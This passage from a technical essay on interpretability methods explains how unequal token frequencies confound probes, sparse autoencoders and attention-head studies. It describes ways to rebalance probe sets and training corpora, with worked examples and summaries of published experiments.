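High accuracy on held-out nouns doesn't rule this out, because nouns drawn from the same source usually have the same imbalance.

Rare tokens have turned up in directions that researchers use to control a model. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines ten principal components meant to govern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The researchers multiplied each component by the unembedding matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens. At one end were words such as "reasoning" and "rationale", and at the other were words of agreement such as "indeed", mixed with rare code tokens such as "MockMvc" that have no clear connection to sycophancy.

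The paper treats the code tokens as noise in the components. These tokens could also come from the method used to read the components, because training tends to push the unembedding vectors of rare tokens in a shared direction. A list of top tokens can't show whether a frequency effect comes from the activations or from the unembedding matrix used to interpret them.

### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary by reducing the error with which it rewrites activations. Grouped by token type, that error is

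L = Σ p_t × (average squared error on type t)

plus, in many designs, a penalty for using too many features. The text that trains the autoencoder is a probe set in the sense used here, since the language model's own weights stay fixed. A feature that removes 10 units of squared error from a token with a 5% share lowers L by 0.5. The same improvement on a token that occurs once per million lowers it by 0.00001. With a limited number of features, training favors the common token.

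Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, tested for this effect in a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They ran single tokens through the model, each preceded only by the beginning-of-text token, and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the reconstruction error fell as the token's frequency in OpenWebText rose. Common tokens also activated fewer features. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The first 21 features in layer 8 included ones for "Pier", "told" and "example", and they judged more than half of the 21 to be uninteresting reconstructions.

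To separate this work from the rest of the dictionary, they gave the autoencoder a lookup table with one vector per token:

reconstruction = dictionary features + constant + lookup vector for the current token

The features then only need to account for what the context adds. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this version matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary autoencoders with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of its features responded strongly to any single token. In three layers of Pythia-1.4B, the autoencoder increased the model's prediction loss by 0.045, 0.055 and 0.121, compared with 0.076, 0.081 and 0.155 without the table. Those autoencoders had seen only 70 million tokens and hadn't finished training.

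Dooms and Wilhelm also scored features by hand without knowing which autoencoder each one came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of autoencoder. They scored only 20 features from multiple autoencoders and call the result preliminary.

The lookup table is good evidence that many dictionary features stand for tokens, but much weaker evidence that unequal token frequencies are the reason. The researchers present that explanation as a hypothesis, and they never trained an autoencoder on text with balanced frequencies. They also found that the last few tokens determine most of what is in an activation, even in later layers, so a dictionary might use many features for tokens even if every token were equally common. The table removes the need for token features under either explanation.

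The decline in error is similarly ambiguous. OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's training text, so tokens common in one are generally common in the other. The autoencoder may reconstruct common tokens better because it was trained on more examples of them, or because GPT-2 learned more regular activations for them. Only the first reason would make the decline an effect of the probe set.

Unequal weighting also affects the scores researchers use to judge a dictionary. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error in all other directions by a factor of about 1/(1 − w₁). Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

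Feature rankings also become less reliable. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing PC1 from the activations before training raised the matching rate among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% across the affected models. However, the imbalance was not enough by itself to make the features unstable. In GPT-2, keeping PC1 and adding a penalty on the size of feature activations raised the rate from 6.4% to 94.9%.

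### Changing the imbalance on purpose

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the probe set's make-up in steps, which none of the dictionary experiments so far did, although they varied concepts instead of token frequencies. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then repeated sentences that were both positive and about science until the two properties had a chosen correlation, from 0 to 1. They trained probes and several kinds of autoencoder on each version for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, keeping the models' weights fixed. For each concept, they picked the feature that tracked it best in training and measured that feature's correlation with the concept on 1,007 test sentences with no built-in correlations.

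Probes and SpADE autoencoders performed consistently up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse, though probes were still the best method up to about 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of sentences, performed consistently even at 1.0. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the best architecture, an analyst may not need to worry about a spurious correlate unless the correlation is nearly complete.

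That conclusion is too optimistic when the correlation is exactly 1. If the science sentences are exactly the positive ones, nothing in the training text distinguishes the two concepts, and the researchers acknowledge that no method can separate them without further assumptions. The main score also averages over all four concepts, including voice and tense, which the researchers left uncorrelated. They trained the shift autoencoders on the last layer and the others on a middle layer, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

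They also tested whether each feature controlled its concept separately from the others. They set the best feature for one concept to five times its maximum activation and measured the effect on every concept with a probe on the last layer. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others. Average selectivity was below 1 for all three types of autoencoder compared, even when the training correlation was only 0.1. Raising the correlation to 0.9 lowered selectivity substantially in only one of six comparisons (from 0.84 to 0.53) and raised it in four. Correlated training text therefore doesn't explain most of the unwanted effects of steering.

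The probes got worse when the researchers changed the correlations and kept the models fixed, which is causal evidence that the probe set can damage a direction. The evidence is indirect for token frequency, which they didn't control, and the sentences are much less varied than ordinary text.

Even so, the correlation levels they tested are realistic for a word list. In the plural example, the average log frequencies of the two groups differ by 1. If log frequency has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group (about a factor of three either way), grammatical number and log frequency correlate at 0.71. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they correlate at 0.93. Narrowing the frequency range within each group makes a list look carefully controlled but brings it closer to the point where a probe can't separate number from rarity.

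## How to rebalance a probe set

Before rebalancing the noun list, the analyst studying the plural head has to find out how common each token was in training and which other properties vary with frequency.

### Counting tokens

The best counts come from the model's training corpus, split by the model's tokenizer. In GPT-2's tokenizer and many others, "keys" after a space, "keys" at the start of a line and "Keys" are three different tokens, so one count for the word can be wrong for all of them. A rare word can also consist of common pieces. If an analyst measures the response to "vulnerable" at its last piece, "able", that piece's frequency has little to do with the word's frequency, so both are worth recording.

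When a model's training corpus isn't public, the analyst needs another source of frequency estimates and should name it. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, used wordfreq, a package of word-frequency estimates. They looked up the exact word form used in each sentence, so "walked" and "walking" had separate values. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, counted words in the first 500,000 samples of The Pile, although their ten models include Llama and Qwen, whose full training corpora aren't public.

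A small text sample gives adequate frequency estimates for common tokens but poor ones for rare tokens. In 10 million tokens of text, a token that occurs 100 times per million appears about 1,000 times, with a random error of about 3%. A token that occurs once per million appears about 10 times, with an error of about 32%. The real error is usually larger because rare words tend to cluster in a few documents.

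### Stating and plotting the comparison

The analyst should write down which classes to compare, at which token, and with which measurement. For the plural head, this could mean comparing its average response to singular and plural nouns at the noun's last token. If the measurement is instead the model's preference for "are" over "is", the frequencies of those two verbs also matter, and balancing the nouns doesn't control for them.

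The next step is to plot log frequency separately for each class, because classes with the same average can have different distributions. For example, if every singular occurs about 32 times per million, while half the plurals occur once per million and half occur 1,000 times, the average log frequency is the same in both classes. But a head that responds only to tokens rarer than 10 per million would respond to half the plurals and none of the singulars. If some nouns appear in several sentences, the plot should count every appearance.

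### Bands and pairs

One approach is to divide the frequency range into bands and take the same number of items from each class in every band, as Makou and colleagues' bands for the Pythia models would allow. Wide bands leave some of the confound in place. In the constructed example, the head's response rises by 1.0 for every tenfold drop in frequency, so if a band spans a ratio of 10 to 1, with the plurals crowded at the bottom and the singulars at the top, nearly the whole apparent effect can remain. Bands with a ratio of 3.5 to 1 limit the remaining effect to 0.54. The analyst should therefore compare the classes' average frequencies within each band and use narrower bands if they differ.

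Alternatively, the analyst can pair each plural with a singular of almost the same frequency. If the paired frequencies differ by at most 0.1 on the log₁₀ scale (about 26%), frequency can account for at most 0.1 of the difference in response.

It is hard to match both frequency and meaning. "Key" and "keys" mean nearly the same thing but differ in frequency, and replacing "keys" with an unrelated plural as common as "key" would change the meaning. One solution is to include some nouns whose plural is more common than their singular, such as the Spanish word for "tooth". If these balance the nouns whose singular is more common, the frequency difference averages out across the list, and each noun is still compared with its own plural.

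### What else changes with frequency

Rare words are split into more tokens, tend to be longer, are more often capitalized, and may belong to different parts of speech. An analyst who replaces frequent nouns with rare ones could change any of these properties.

*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes a stimulus set for studying attention heads that controls for several confounds. Its 100 target words are 50 nouns, 25 verbs and 25 adjectives, and roughly a third each are of high, middle and low frequency. Every word in every sentence is a single GPT-2 token, and the unrelated words used as controls match the targets in frequency.

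*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) used controls that also work when the words are already fixed. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a token belonged to a category, such as animals, from its row in the unembedding matrix. The probes could have relied on the token's frequency, length, row size, preceding space or type. As a first control, the researchers predicted the category from those five properties alone. They also trained probes on random sets of tokens with matching properties, and on category labels shuffled among tokens with similar properties. If a probe does as well on the random sets or shuffled labels as on the real categories, its success isn't evidence that it has found the category.

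When there are too few single-token words, researchers can control for token count in the regression instead. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses single-token words for the two competing answers where possible, and otherwise includes the difference in their token counts as a separate variable in the regression. This works only if the regression correctly describes how token count affects the result.

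Cho and colleagues controlled for token count by restricting which words they used. They first inserted 800 words into 150 questions, such as one about the gender of the person named, and measured how far each word moved the model's answer from the average over all the words. Rarer words and words with more specific meanings moved it further. The extra tokens in rare words could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the measurement with only two-token words. They found the same pattern in eight models. They plot the comparison but don't quantify how much the relationship weakened.

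The two-token control makes token count an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't balance frequency. In the full word list, famous landmarks average 0.22 occurrences per million and everyday objects average 51.36, so rarity and specific meaning remain hard to separate. The control's result also doesn't cover the many common words that are single tokens.

### Rerunning the whole analysis

After balancing the set, the analyst should repeat every step that used the unbalanced set. This means recomputing the mean for centring, the principal components and the averages for mean ablation, retraining any probes, and choosing the component again.

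Suppose the analyst searched pythia-1b's 128 heads on the old list and picked the one with the strongest preference for plurals. That search favored heads that respond to rare words. If the analyst now scores only the chosen head on the balanced list, its preference may disappear, and a real plural head among the other 127 may go unnoticed.

Testing an existing probe on frequency-balanced nouns shows whether its direction still separates singulars from plurals, while training a new probe on them shows whether any direction in that layer does. The existing probe can fail because it learned to rely on rarity, even if the layer also carries information about grammatical number.

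The analyst should keep everything else the same, including the layer, the probe's settings and the rule for choosing components. The analyst should also put all sentences that share a noun in either the training set or the test set, as He and colleagues did for most of their probes. Otherwise a probe can score well by memorizing which nouns are plural.

### Four ways to balance

| Method | When it suits | Main cost |
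|---|---|---|
| Dropping items | Large sets in which the classes overlap well | Fewer items, and possibly easier ones |
| Weighting items | Averages, covariances and probe training | A few rare items can dominate the result |
| Matching pairs | Lists with good data on each word | Many words find no partner |
| Writing new prompts | Sets that lack rare or common examples | New text differs in more than frequency |

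To compare the costs, suppose the analyst has 900 frequent and 100 rare singulars, along with 500 frequent and 500 rare plurals.

The simplest method is to drop nouns at random until both classes have the same number in each frequency band. Keeping 500 frequent and 100 rare nouns from each class leaves 600 singulars and 600 plurals, so the result mostly describes frequent nouns. If frequent and rare nouns should count equally, the analyst can keep 100 frequent and 100 rare nouns per class.

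Dropping can also make a task look easier than it is. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) used dropping to control for brain size when predicting gender from brain scans. Accuracy was higher than it should have been, and they used simulations to trace this to dropping, which tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. An analyst can check for the same bias by testing the new probe on the dropped nouns. If it does much worse on those than on held-out nouns from the balanced list, dropping has probably made the task easier.

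Weighting keeps all the nouns. To make the two frequency groups count equally among the singulars, each rare noun gets nine times the weight of a frequent one. But the weighted average is less precise than an ordinary average of 1,000 nouns, because it relies heavily on 100 of them. If the responses are independent and equally variable, with variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is

σ² × Σw² / (Σw)²

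An ordinary average of *n* nouns has a variance of σ²/n, so the weighted set is as precise as an unweighted set of size

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here the weights add up to 900 × 1 + 100 × 9 = 1,800, and their squares add up to 900 × 1 + 100 × 81 = 9,000, so the effective sample size is 1,800² / 9,000 = 360.

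That is better than the 200 singulars left after dropping frequent nouns to match the number of rare ones, but far below 1,000. Adding frequent nouns hardly helps, because with 100 rare nouns the effective sample size cannot exceed 400. If the list had 990 frequent nouns and only 10 rare ones, the effective sample size would be about 40, and one unusual noun could noticeably change the result.

Repeating the rare nouns is equivalent to giving them more weight, but it can also put copies of the same noun in both the training set and the test set.

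Pair matching keeps only nouns that have a close match in the other class. The analyst then compares the two responses within each pair, which removes the effect of properties the two nouns share. This can be more precise than comparing class averages, but stricter matching leaves fewer pairs, and matching on frequency, length and part of speech together can leave very few.

When existing prompts can't supply a balanced set, the analyst can write new ones. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, did this to stop a model's preference for particular words from affecting the result. Gemma 4-e4b read two short documents, one labelled as more recent, that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". Fitch measured its preference for "Waterfall" over "Agile" in four versions of each prompt. In e₁ and e₂ the recent document recommended "Waterfall", in e₃ and e₄ it recommended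 "Agile", and each pair included both orders of the documents. The effect of the recent label is

(e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

If the model is biased toward "Waterfall", perhaps because the word is more common, that bias adds the same amount to all four measurements and cancels out. In a pilot without this design, word biases created an artificial difference of 1.58 nats (natural-log units), about six times the effect of document order in the study's cleanest condition. Fitch judged the pilot data too poor to support the main results, so the figure is only an illustration. The main study covers 13 word pairs and the outputs of one model.

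This design cancels a frequency effect only if the effect adds the same amount everywhere. If the model attends more to the recent label when the words are rare, the calculation won't remove that difference. The design also requires words that can take either role. The noun "keys" can't be singular in half the prompts, so new prompts for the plural head would need new nouns.

### Regenerating sentences at set frequencies

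White and Arase replaced the words throughout a large set of prompts. They started with BLiMP, a grammar test of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. One pair is "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", and the test has 67 types of pair. A model answers correctly if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

For each of the 67 types, they generated 1,000 new pairs in each of three frequency ranges. The Head range covers words that occur about 3 to 316 times per million, the Tail range about 0.25 to 1.6, and the XTail range about 0.016 to 0.16. They changed nouns, verbs and adjectives but did not change names or function words such as "the". To get enough rare words, they expanded the original generator's vocabulary and labelled the new words with the properties its templates required, such as whether a verb takes an object.

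| Sentence set | Average accuracy of seven base models |
|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | 79.7% |
| Head | 77.5% |
| Tail | 76.9% |
| XTail | 76.0% |

Accuracy is 3.7 percentage points lower on the rarest sentences than on the original ones, but most of that drop isn't an effect of rarity. The original and Head sets contain words of similar frequency, yet average accuracy falls by 2.2 points between them. Accuracy falls in six of the seven models, and the median drop is 1.6 points. White and Arase attribute this gap to regeneration, which changed the words and the combinations they appear in. The gap comes mainly from a few constructions, and the largest average drop is from 71.0% to 46.8%.

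The fall from Head to XTail is only 1.5 points. This comparison is better evidence about frequency because the same procedure generated both sets. An analyst who writes rare prompts should therefore also write common ones in the same way and compare the two sets.

The average decline is small, but accuracy changed more on particular constructions, so an analyst who reports only the average over a balanced set could miss these changes. When White and Arase asked six base models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy fell by 15.1 points from Head to XTail on one type of passive and rose by 5.0 points on subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. They suggest that passives require knowledge of the particular verb, while agreement is visible in the word endings.

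The new sentences also differ in token count. Head and XTail sentences have nearly the same number of words (7.84 and 7.86), but average 9.73 and 14.00 tokens. When White and Arase kept only pairs of sentences from the two sets whose token counts differed by at most one, 33.6% of the pairs remained and the average decline grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. When they required equal token counts, 20.7% remained and the decline was 2.7 points. Token count therefore doesn't explain the decline, although the growth could come from which sentences were kept.

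These experiments measure only the models' outputs, but an analyst could also record a model's activations on the same sentences and use them as a probe set for many grammatical tasks.

### When the classes barely overlap

When almost all the plurals are rare and almost all the singulars are common, matching keeps only the narrow frequency range where the classes overlap. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women for physical strength, which would discard much of the data at the high and low ends. The remaining sample has less statistical power.

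If singulars and plurals overlap in frequency only between 20 and 30 occurrences per million, the analyst can claim only that the head prefers plurals among nouns in that range. The data can't show whether it does so among nouns that occur once or 1,000 times per million. Adding more nouns from the overlap would make the result more precise without extending it to other frequencies.

Subtracting the effect of frequency with a regression keeps the whole list, but it fills gaps in the data with an assumption about the shape of the effect. Suppose an attention head doesn't respond to grammatical number at all. Its response is 1.0 for nouns that occur at least 100 times per million and rises by 1.0 for every tenfold drop below that. A regression that assumes a straight line in log frequency would misfit this response and could attribute part of the error to number.

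| Nouns | Occurrences per million | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Singular | 100 | 1.0 |
| Plural | 10 | 2.0 |
| Plural | 1 | 3.0 |

A regression that fits one straight-line effect of log frequency to both classes estimates that the response rises by 0.5 for each tenfold drop in frequency. The typical singular is 100 times more common than the typical plural, so the regression attributes 1.0 of the 1.5 difference in average response to frequency and the remaining 0.5 to plurality. That 0.5 is entirely an error caused by fitting a straight line to a frequency effect that bends. If the list contained singulars at 10 per million, their response of 2.0 would expose the error.

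An analyst may not find enough suitable words in the intended frequency range. For some constructions, White and Arase had only a short list of suitable verbs or adjectives, and when too few were in range, their generator used the nearest words outside it. In one construction, only 11.9% of the critical words in the acceptable Tail sentences were in range, and none were in the XTail sentences. They treat the results for several such constructions as descriptive. Other analysts should also report the share of critical words in range, because labeling a set "rare" doesn't guarantee that the critical word in each sentence is rare.

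### Comparing with a random subsample

Balancing usually makes the probe set smaller, and a probe with fewer training examples tends to do worse whether or not it relied on frequency. Suppose a probe scores 92% after training on the full set, 81% after training on the balanced set, and 82% after training on random subsamples the same size as the balanced set. About 10 of the 11 points lost then come from the smaller training set, and only about one from balancing.

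In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) made this comparison while investigating whether a model's activations show when it learned something. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn, each about a different group of famous people, and replaced the names with random strings so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. Linear probes then distinguished people in the first dataset from people in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, even for people who weren't in the probes' training data. When the model was trained on all six datasets mixed together from the start, accuracy was at chance level, 50%.

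The probes might have relied on something simpler than training order, such as larger activations or greater confidence for recent material. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model in two stages and calculated six statistics of its activations and seven of its logits. They balanced each group jointly. For the activations, they divided each of the six statistics into bins and kept equal numbers of examples from the two stages within each combination of bins. This also balances combinations of properties, such as a large activation vector with unusually uneven values.

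Joint balancing uses up data quickly. With 15 bins for each of six statistics, there are about 11.4 million combinations, but the probes had at most 12,800 training examples, so most combinations must be empty. Finer bins leave fewer examples that can be matched with one from the other stage.

The researchers trained probes on the balanced data, on a random subsample of the same size and on the full data, then tested them all on the same held-out examples. Balancing the activation statistics reduced accuracy more than random subsampling at only two of the last ten token positions. Balancing the logit statistics had a larger effect at the same two positions. Balancing measures of confidence and variety, based on 20 sampled continuations of each prompt, lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. Most of the signal remained in all these tests.

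This is good evidence that none of these groups of statistics explains the probes' success by itself. The researchers balanced the groups separately, so the test doesn't rule out a combination of activation size and confidence. They didn't balance token frequency, but because the names were random, frequency is unlikely to differ systematically between the stages.

An analyst who balances for frequency can use the same three conditions. Several random subsamples are better than one because they show how much accuracy varies by chance. Each should have the same number of singulars and the same number of plurals as the balanced set. If the analyst weights nouns instead of dropping them, the equivalent control is to shuffle the weights among the nouns in each class, which keeps the effective sample size the same without balancing frequency.

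A random subsample controls for the amount of data but not for its difficulty. It keeps roughly the same proportion of hard examples as the full set, so it can't correct the bias that Snoek and colleagues found. Controlling for the amount of data matters less for average responses than for other measurements, because a smaller sample makes an average less precise without biasing it. A smaller sample also lowers the accuracy of a trained probe and can exaggerate the variance of the top principal components.

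### Common failures

If the frequency estimates are badly wrong because the counts come from the wrong corpus, words in the "rare" bands won't be consistently harder for the model to predict. White and Arase checked this by calculating the average log probability per word in acceptable sentences. This average fell as words got rarer in all seven base models, with rank correlations of at least 0.979. The result supports their frequency scale as a whole, but individual words could still be in the wrong band. If many words change bands when the analyst switches to a second source of counts, the bands aren't reliable.

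Adding rare words can introduce a new confound, because they can make sentences unclear as well as unfamiliar. White and Arase asked three native English speakers to choose the acceptable sentence in 720 pairs. For constructions on which the models did worse with rare words, the speakers couldn't decide in 15.6% of judgments on the frequent-word set (Head) and 32.5% on the rare-word set (XTail). They blamed unknown words for 1.8% of the undecided cases in Head and 53.8% in XTail. Keeping only the pairs that at least two speakers answered as intended reduced the models' decline on rare words from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Unclear sentences therefore probably account for some of the apparent effect of rarity, but the filter kept different proportions of each set, so the size of the change is only a rough guide.

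A probe set can have balanced classes but still be dominated by a few tokens, as when 500 singular and 500 plural sentences repeat the same few nouns. An analyst can detect this by calculating the effective sample size with each word's share of the occurrences, *p*, as its weight. The shares add up to 1, so the formula becomes 1/Σp². The original BLiMP contains 2,607 different lemmas (dictionary forms, such as "walk" for "walked") in the positions that White and Arase studied, but the effective number is 441. The XTail set has 15,111, with an effective number of 2,660. Another warning sign is a result that changes substantially when the analyst removes the most common noun from each class.

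The most direct check on a balanced set is to try to predict the class from frequency alone. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares three corrections for sex and recruitment site, partly by testing whether those two variables alone could still predict drinking. On a balanced noun list, a classifier that receives only log frequency should do no better than guessing. The classifier should be able to learn nonlinear relationships, or it will miss cases where the classes have the same average log frequency but one contains both the rarest and the most common nouns.

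## How to rebalance the training corpus and retrain

Even if the plural head passes every check on the balanced noun list, it may have developed because plurals were rarer in the training corpus. Testing this requires retraining the model on text without that imbalance.

Some retraining experiments keep the token frequencies and destroy another property of the text, such as word order. This supports different conclusions than rebalancing does, but it is easier, because scrambling a text takes one line of code, while changing its word frequencies without altering anything else is hard.

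| Change to the training text | If the mechanism still develops | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the frequencies, keep the structure | It doesn't need the imbalance | It needs the imbalance, or something else the edit removed |
| Keep the frequencies, destroy the structure | It doesn't need that structure | Frequencies alone aren't enough to produce it |

If a mechanism fails to develop on scrambled text, the analyst still can't call it frequency-robust, because it may need both the structure of the original text and the imbalance in its token frequencies.

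### Choosing what to balance

"Keys" can be rare in absolute terms, rare compared with "key", or part of a class, plural nouns, that is less common than singular nouns. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained copies of BERT from scratch and controlled the frequencies of verb forms. BERT often chose the correct form for subject-verb pairs it had never seen, which suggests that it had learned a rule. But its choices also depended on how common a verb form was, both in absolute terms and compared with the verb's other form, so balancing only one of these frequencies leaves the other as a confound.

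The explanation to test for the plural head is that the model treats "singular" as the default because singular nouns are more common overall, so the retraining corpus should contain equal numbers of singular and plural nouns. Suppose the original corpus contains 150 million singular nouns and 50 million plural ones. Deleting sentences until there are 50 million of each would discard much of the corpus. Repeating sentences rich in plurals keeps the text but encourages the model to memorize them. Rewriting sentences is the least wasteful option. If the analyst changes a third of the singulars to plurals, so that "The key is on the table" becomes "The keys are on the table", there are 100 million of each.

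Rewriting also makes "are" more common and "is" less common, so if the plural head is weaker in the new model, the change in verb frequencies might be the cause. Rewriting may also make the text awkward. To control for the awkwardness, the analyst can build a comparison corpus by rewriting the same number of nouns while preserving the imbalance, changing 25 million singulars to plurals and 25 million plurals to singulars.

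The singular and plural nouns also need to be matched again. The old list paired them by their frequencies in the old corpus, and those pairs probably don't have matching frequencies in the new one.

### Keeping the rest the same

All the runs need the same architecture, number of training tokens, learning rate and weight decay. Weight decay matters here because it affects rare tokens more than common ones. The runs also need the same tokenizer, because byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from frequencies and might split nouns differently if it were refitted to the rebalanced corpus. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, kept the text the same and enlarged the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, which made the token frequencies more uneven.

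Training on equal numbers of tokens can still repeat some corpora more than others. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained models on five corpora with the same maximum number of updates. By the checkpoints used for testing, the models had gone through the Python corpus about 6.8 times but had covered only 35% of the assembly-code corpus. Deleting sentences causes a milder version of this problem, because training on a fixed number of tokens then repeats the remaining sentences more often.

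Each corpus also needs several training runs, because runs differ even on the same data. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories that included a retrieval task, in which the model had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Only the random seed changed, but Xu's method picked out a different set of heads each time. In one model, ablating four heads in layer 0 reduced accuracy from 98% to 40%. In another, the method picked out heads in layers 6 and 7, and ablating the same-numbered heads in the first model had no effect. However, ablating the same-numbered four layer-0 heads in the second model reduced its accuracy from 53% to 25%.

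An analyst who looks for the plural head only at its old position might find nothing there and blame the corpus for a change that a new seed would also have caused. It is safer to define the head by its function before retraining, for example as any head that responds more to plurals than to equally rare singulars and whose ablation makes the model worse at choosing "are". The analyst then searches all the heads of every new model and compares the effect of ablating the head with the effect of ablating several random sets of heads in the same layers. A single random set isn't enough, because results can vary widely between sets. When Xu ablated one random set of heads in Pythia-1B, accuracy on a copying task rose from 4% to 36%, while eight other random sets gave an average accuracy of 8%.

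Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, reduced the noise between runs by pairing each model trained on altered text with a reference model. Both models in a pair started from the same initial weights and were trained on the remaining sentences in the same order. If the alteration had no effect, all five pairs would differ in the predicted direction with probability 1/32. For three pairs the probability is 1/8, so three seeds can't provide strong evidence by this test, however large the difference is.

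A mechanism that seems to be missing from a balanced model may just need more training to form. In the retrieval experiment, one model had reached 98% accuracy by step 800, while another was at 53% at step 2,000. The analyst should therefore compare models at equal performance as well as at the same training step.

Equal loss is poor evidence that two models perform equally well if each loss is measured on that model's own corpus. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, a model that has learned only the token frequencies has a loss of about 7.6 nats on text that follows Zipf's law exactly, but 10.8 nats on text where all tokens are equally common. Both models should therefore be scored on the same held-out text, preferably with one sample from each corpus, and on a task such as choosing between "is" and "are".

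### Continuing training on another corpus

The mildest intervention leaves the original training alone and then continues with different text. Xu studied a circuit of induction heads in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, which trained for 17,600 steps on a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, before switching to OpenWebText. When a sequence contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends to B, which helps the model predict B next.

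Five of the model's 144 heads gave B at least 50 times the attention it would get if they spread their attention evenly. The same five passed this threshold at the end of the OpenWebText phase, with almost the same selectivity. Xu concluded that the method identifies "structural specialization rather than corpus statistics".

The five heads stayed the same, but this doesn't show that they are independent of token frequency, because the frequencies probably changed very little. Chung and Kim compared OpenWebText with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and found that their most common words largely overlap. The top 2,500 words make up 75.5% of OpenWebText and 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu. Plain FineWeb may differ somewhat from its educational subset, but it is also English web text.

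The timing also weakens the test. The model's induction heads became active between steps 800 and 1,000, long before the switch, and the second phase covered only about half a billion tokens. Such a late change can show whether a circuit persists but not what made it form, since a circuit that formed because of an imbalance could remain after the imbalance was removed, as long as it still helped the model or at least did no harm. Xu acknowledges that the corpora were similar, the continuation was short and the model was already well trained, and suggests that code or multilingual text might reveal changes.

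The test sequences were also unlikely to reveal whether the circuit had become worse at copying rare tokens. Their repeated tokens came from vocabulary positions 100 to 10,000, which mostly belong to common tokens.

Changing the mixture of text had a clearer effect in fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject or task, such as false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

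Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these traces. The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting on a concept that all the fine-tuning samples share. Mixing makes that concept a smaller part of the data, but it also makes the associated words less frequent, so the result doesn't show which change removed the traces. In some cases, mixing also made the models worse at learning what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. A faint trace may then mean only that the model learned less, so analysts who use this method should measure the trained behavior as well as the trace.

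### Removing chosen sentences

Deleting part of the corpus and starting again from the first step can show what a mechanism needs in order to form. Dai and colleagues wanted to know which sentences teach a model a grammatical rule when they aren't direct examples of it. They trained five reference models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP. For each phenomenon, they gave every training sentence an influence score, which estimates how much the model's grammatical preferences would respond if that sentence had more weight in training:

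r = qᵀBg / √(gᵀBg)

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss on the training sentence, *q* is the gradient of an objective built from the grammar test, and *B* approximates the inverse Hessian of the training loss. A sentence gets a high score if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that improves the model's grammatical choices. The denominator stops sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking.

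The researchers set aside direct examples of each phenomenon, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar mean log word frequencies. Removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

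The frequency matching makes it unlikely that the influential sentences mattered only because their words were unusually common or rare. But it works on averages, so it can't rule out an effect of particular words. For example, influential sentences for reflexive pronouns might often contain "themselves", and removing thousands of them would make that word rarer. The researchers partly addressed this concern with another comparison, in which they removed the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary was most similar to the test's. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences, even though it took away more of the test's words.

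The effects were also specific. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on others by a median of 0.3. But the largest drops tended to be in phenomena the models had barely learned, and Dai and colleagues note that the removal may only have shifted preferences tied to BLiMP's sentence templates there.

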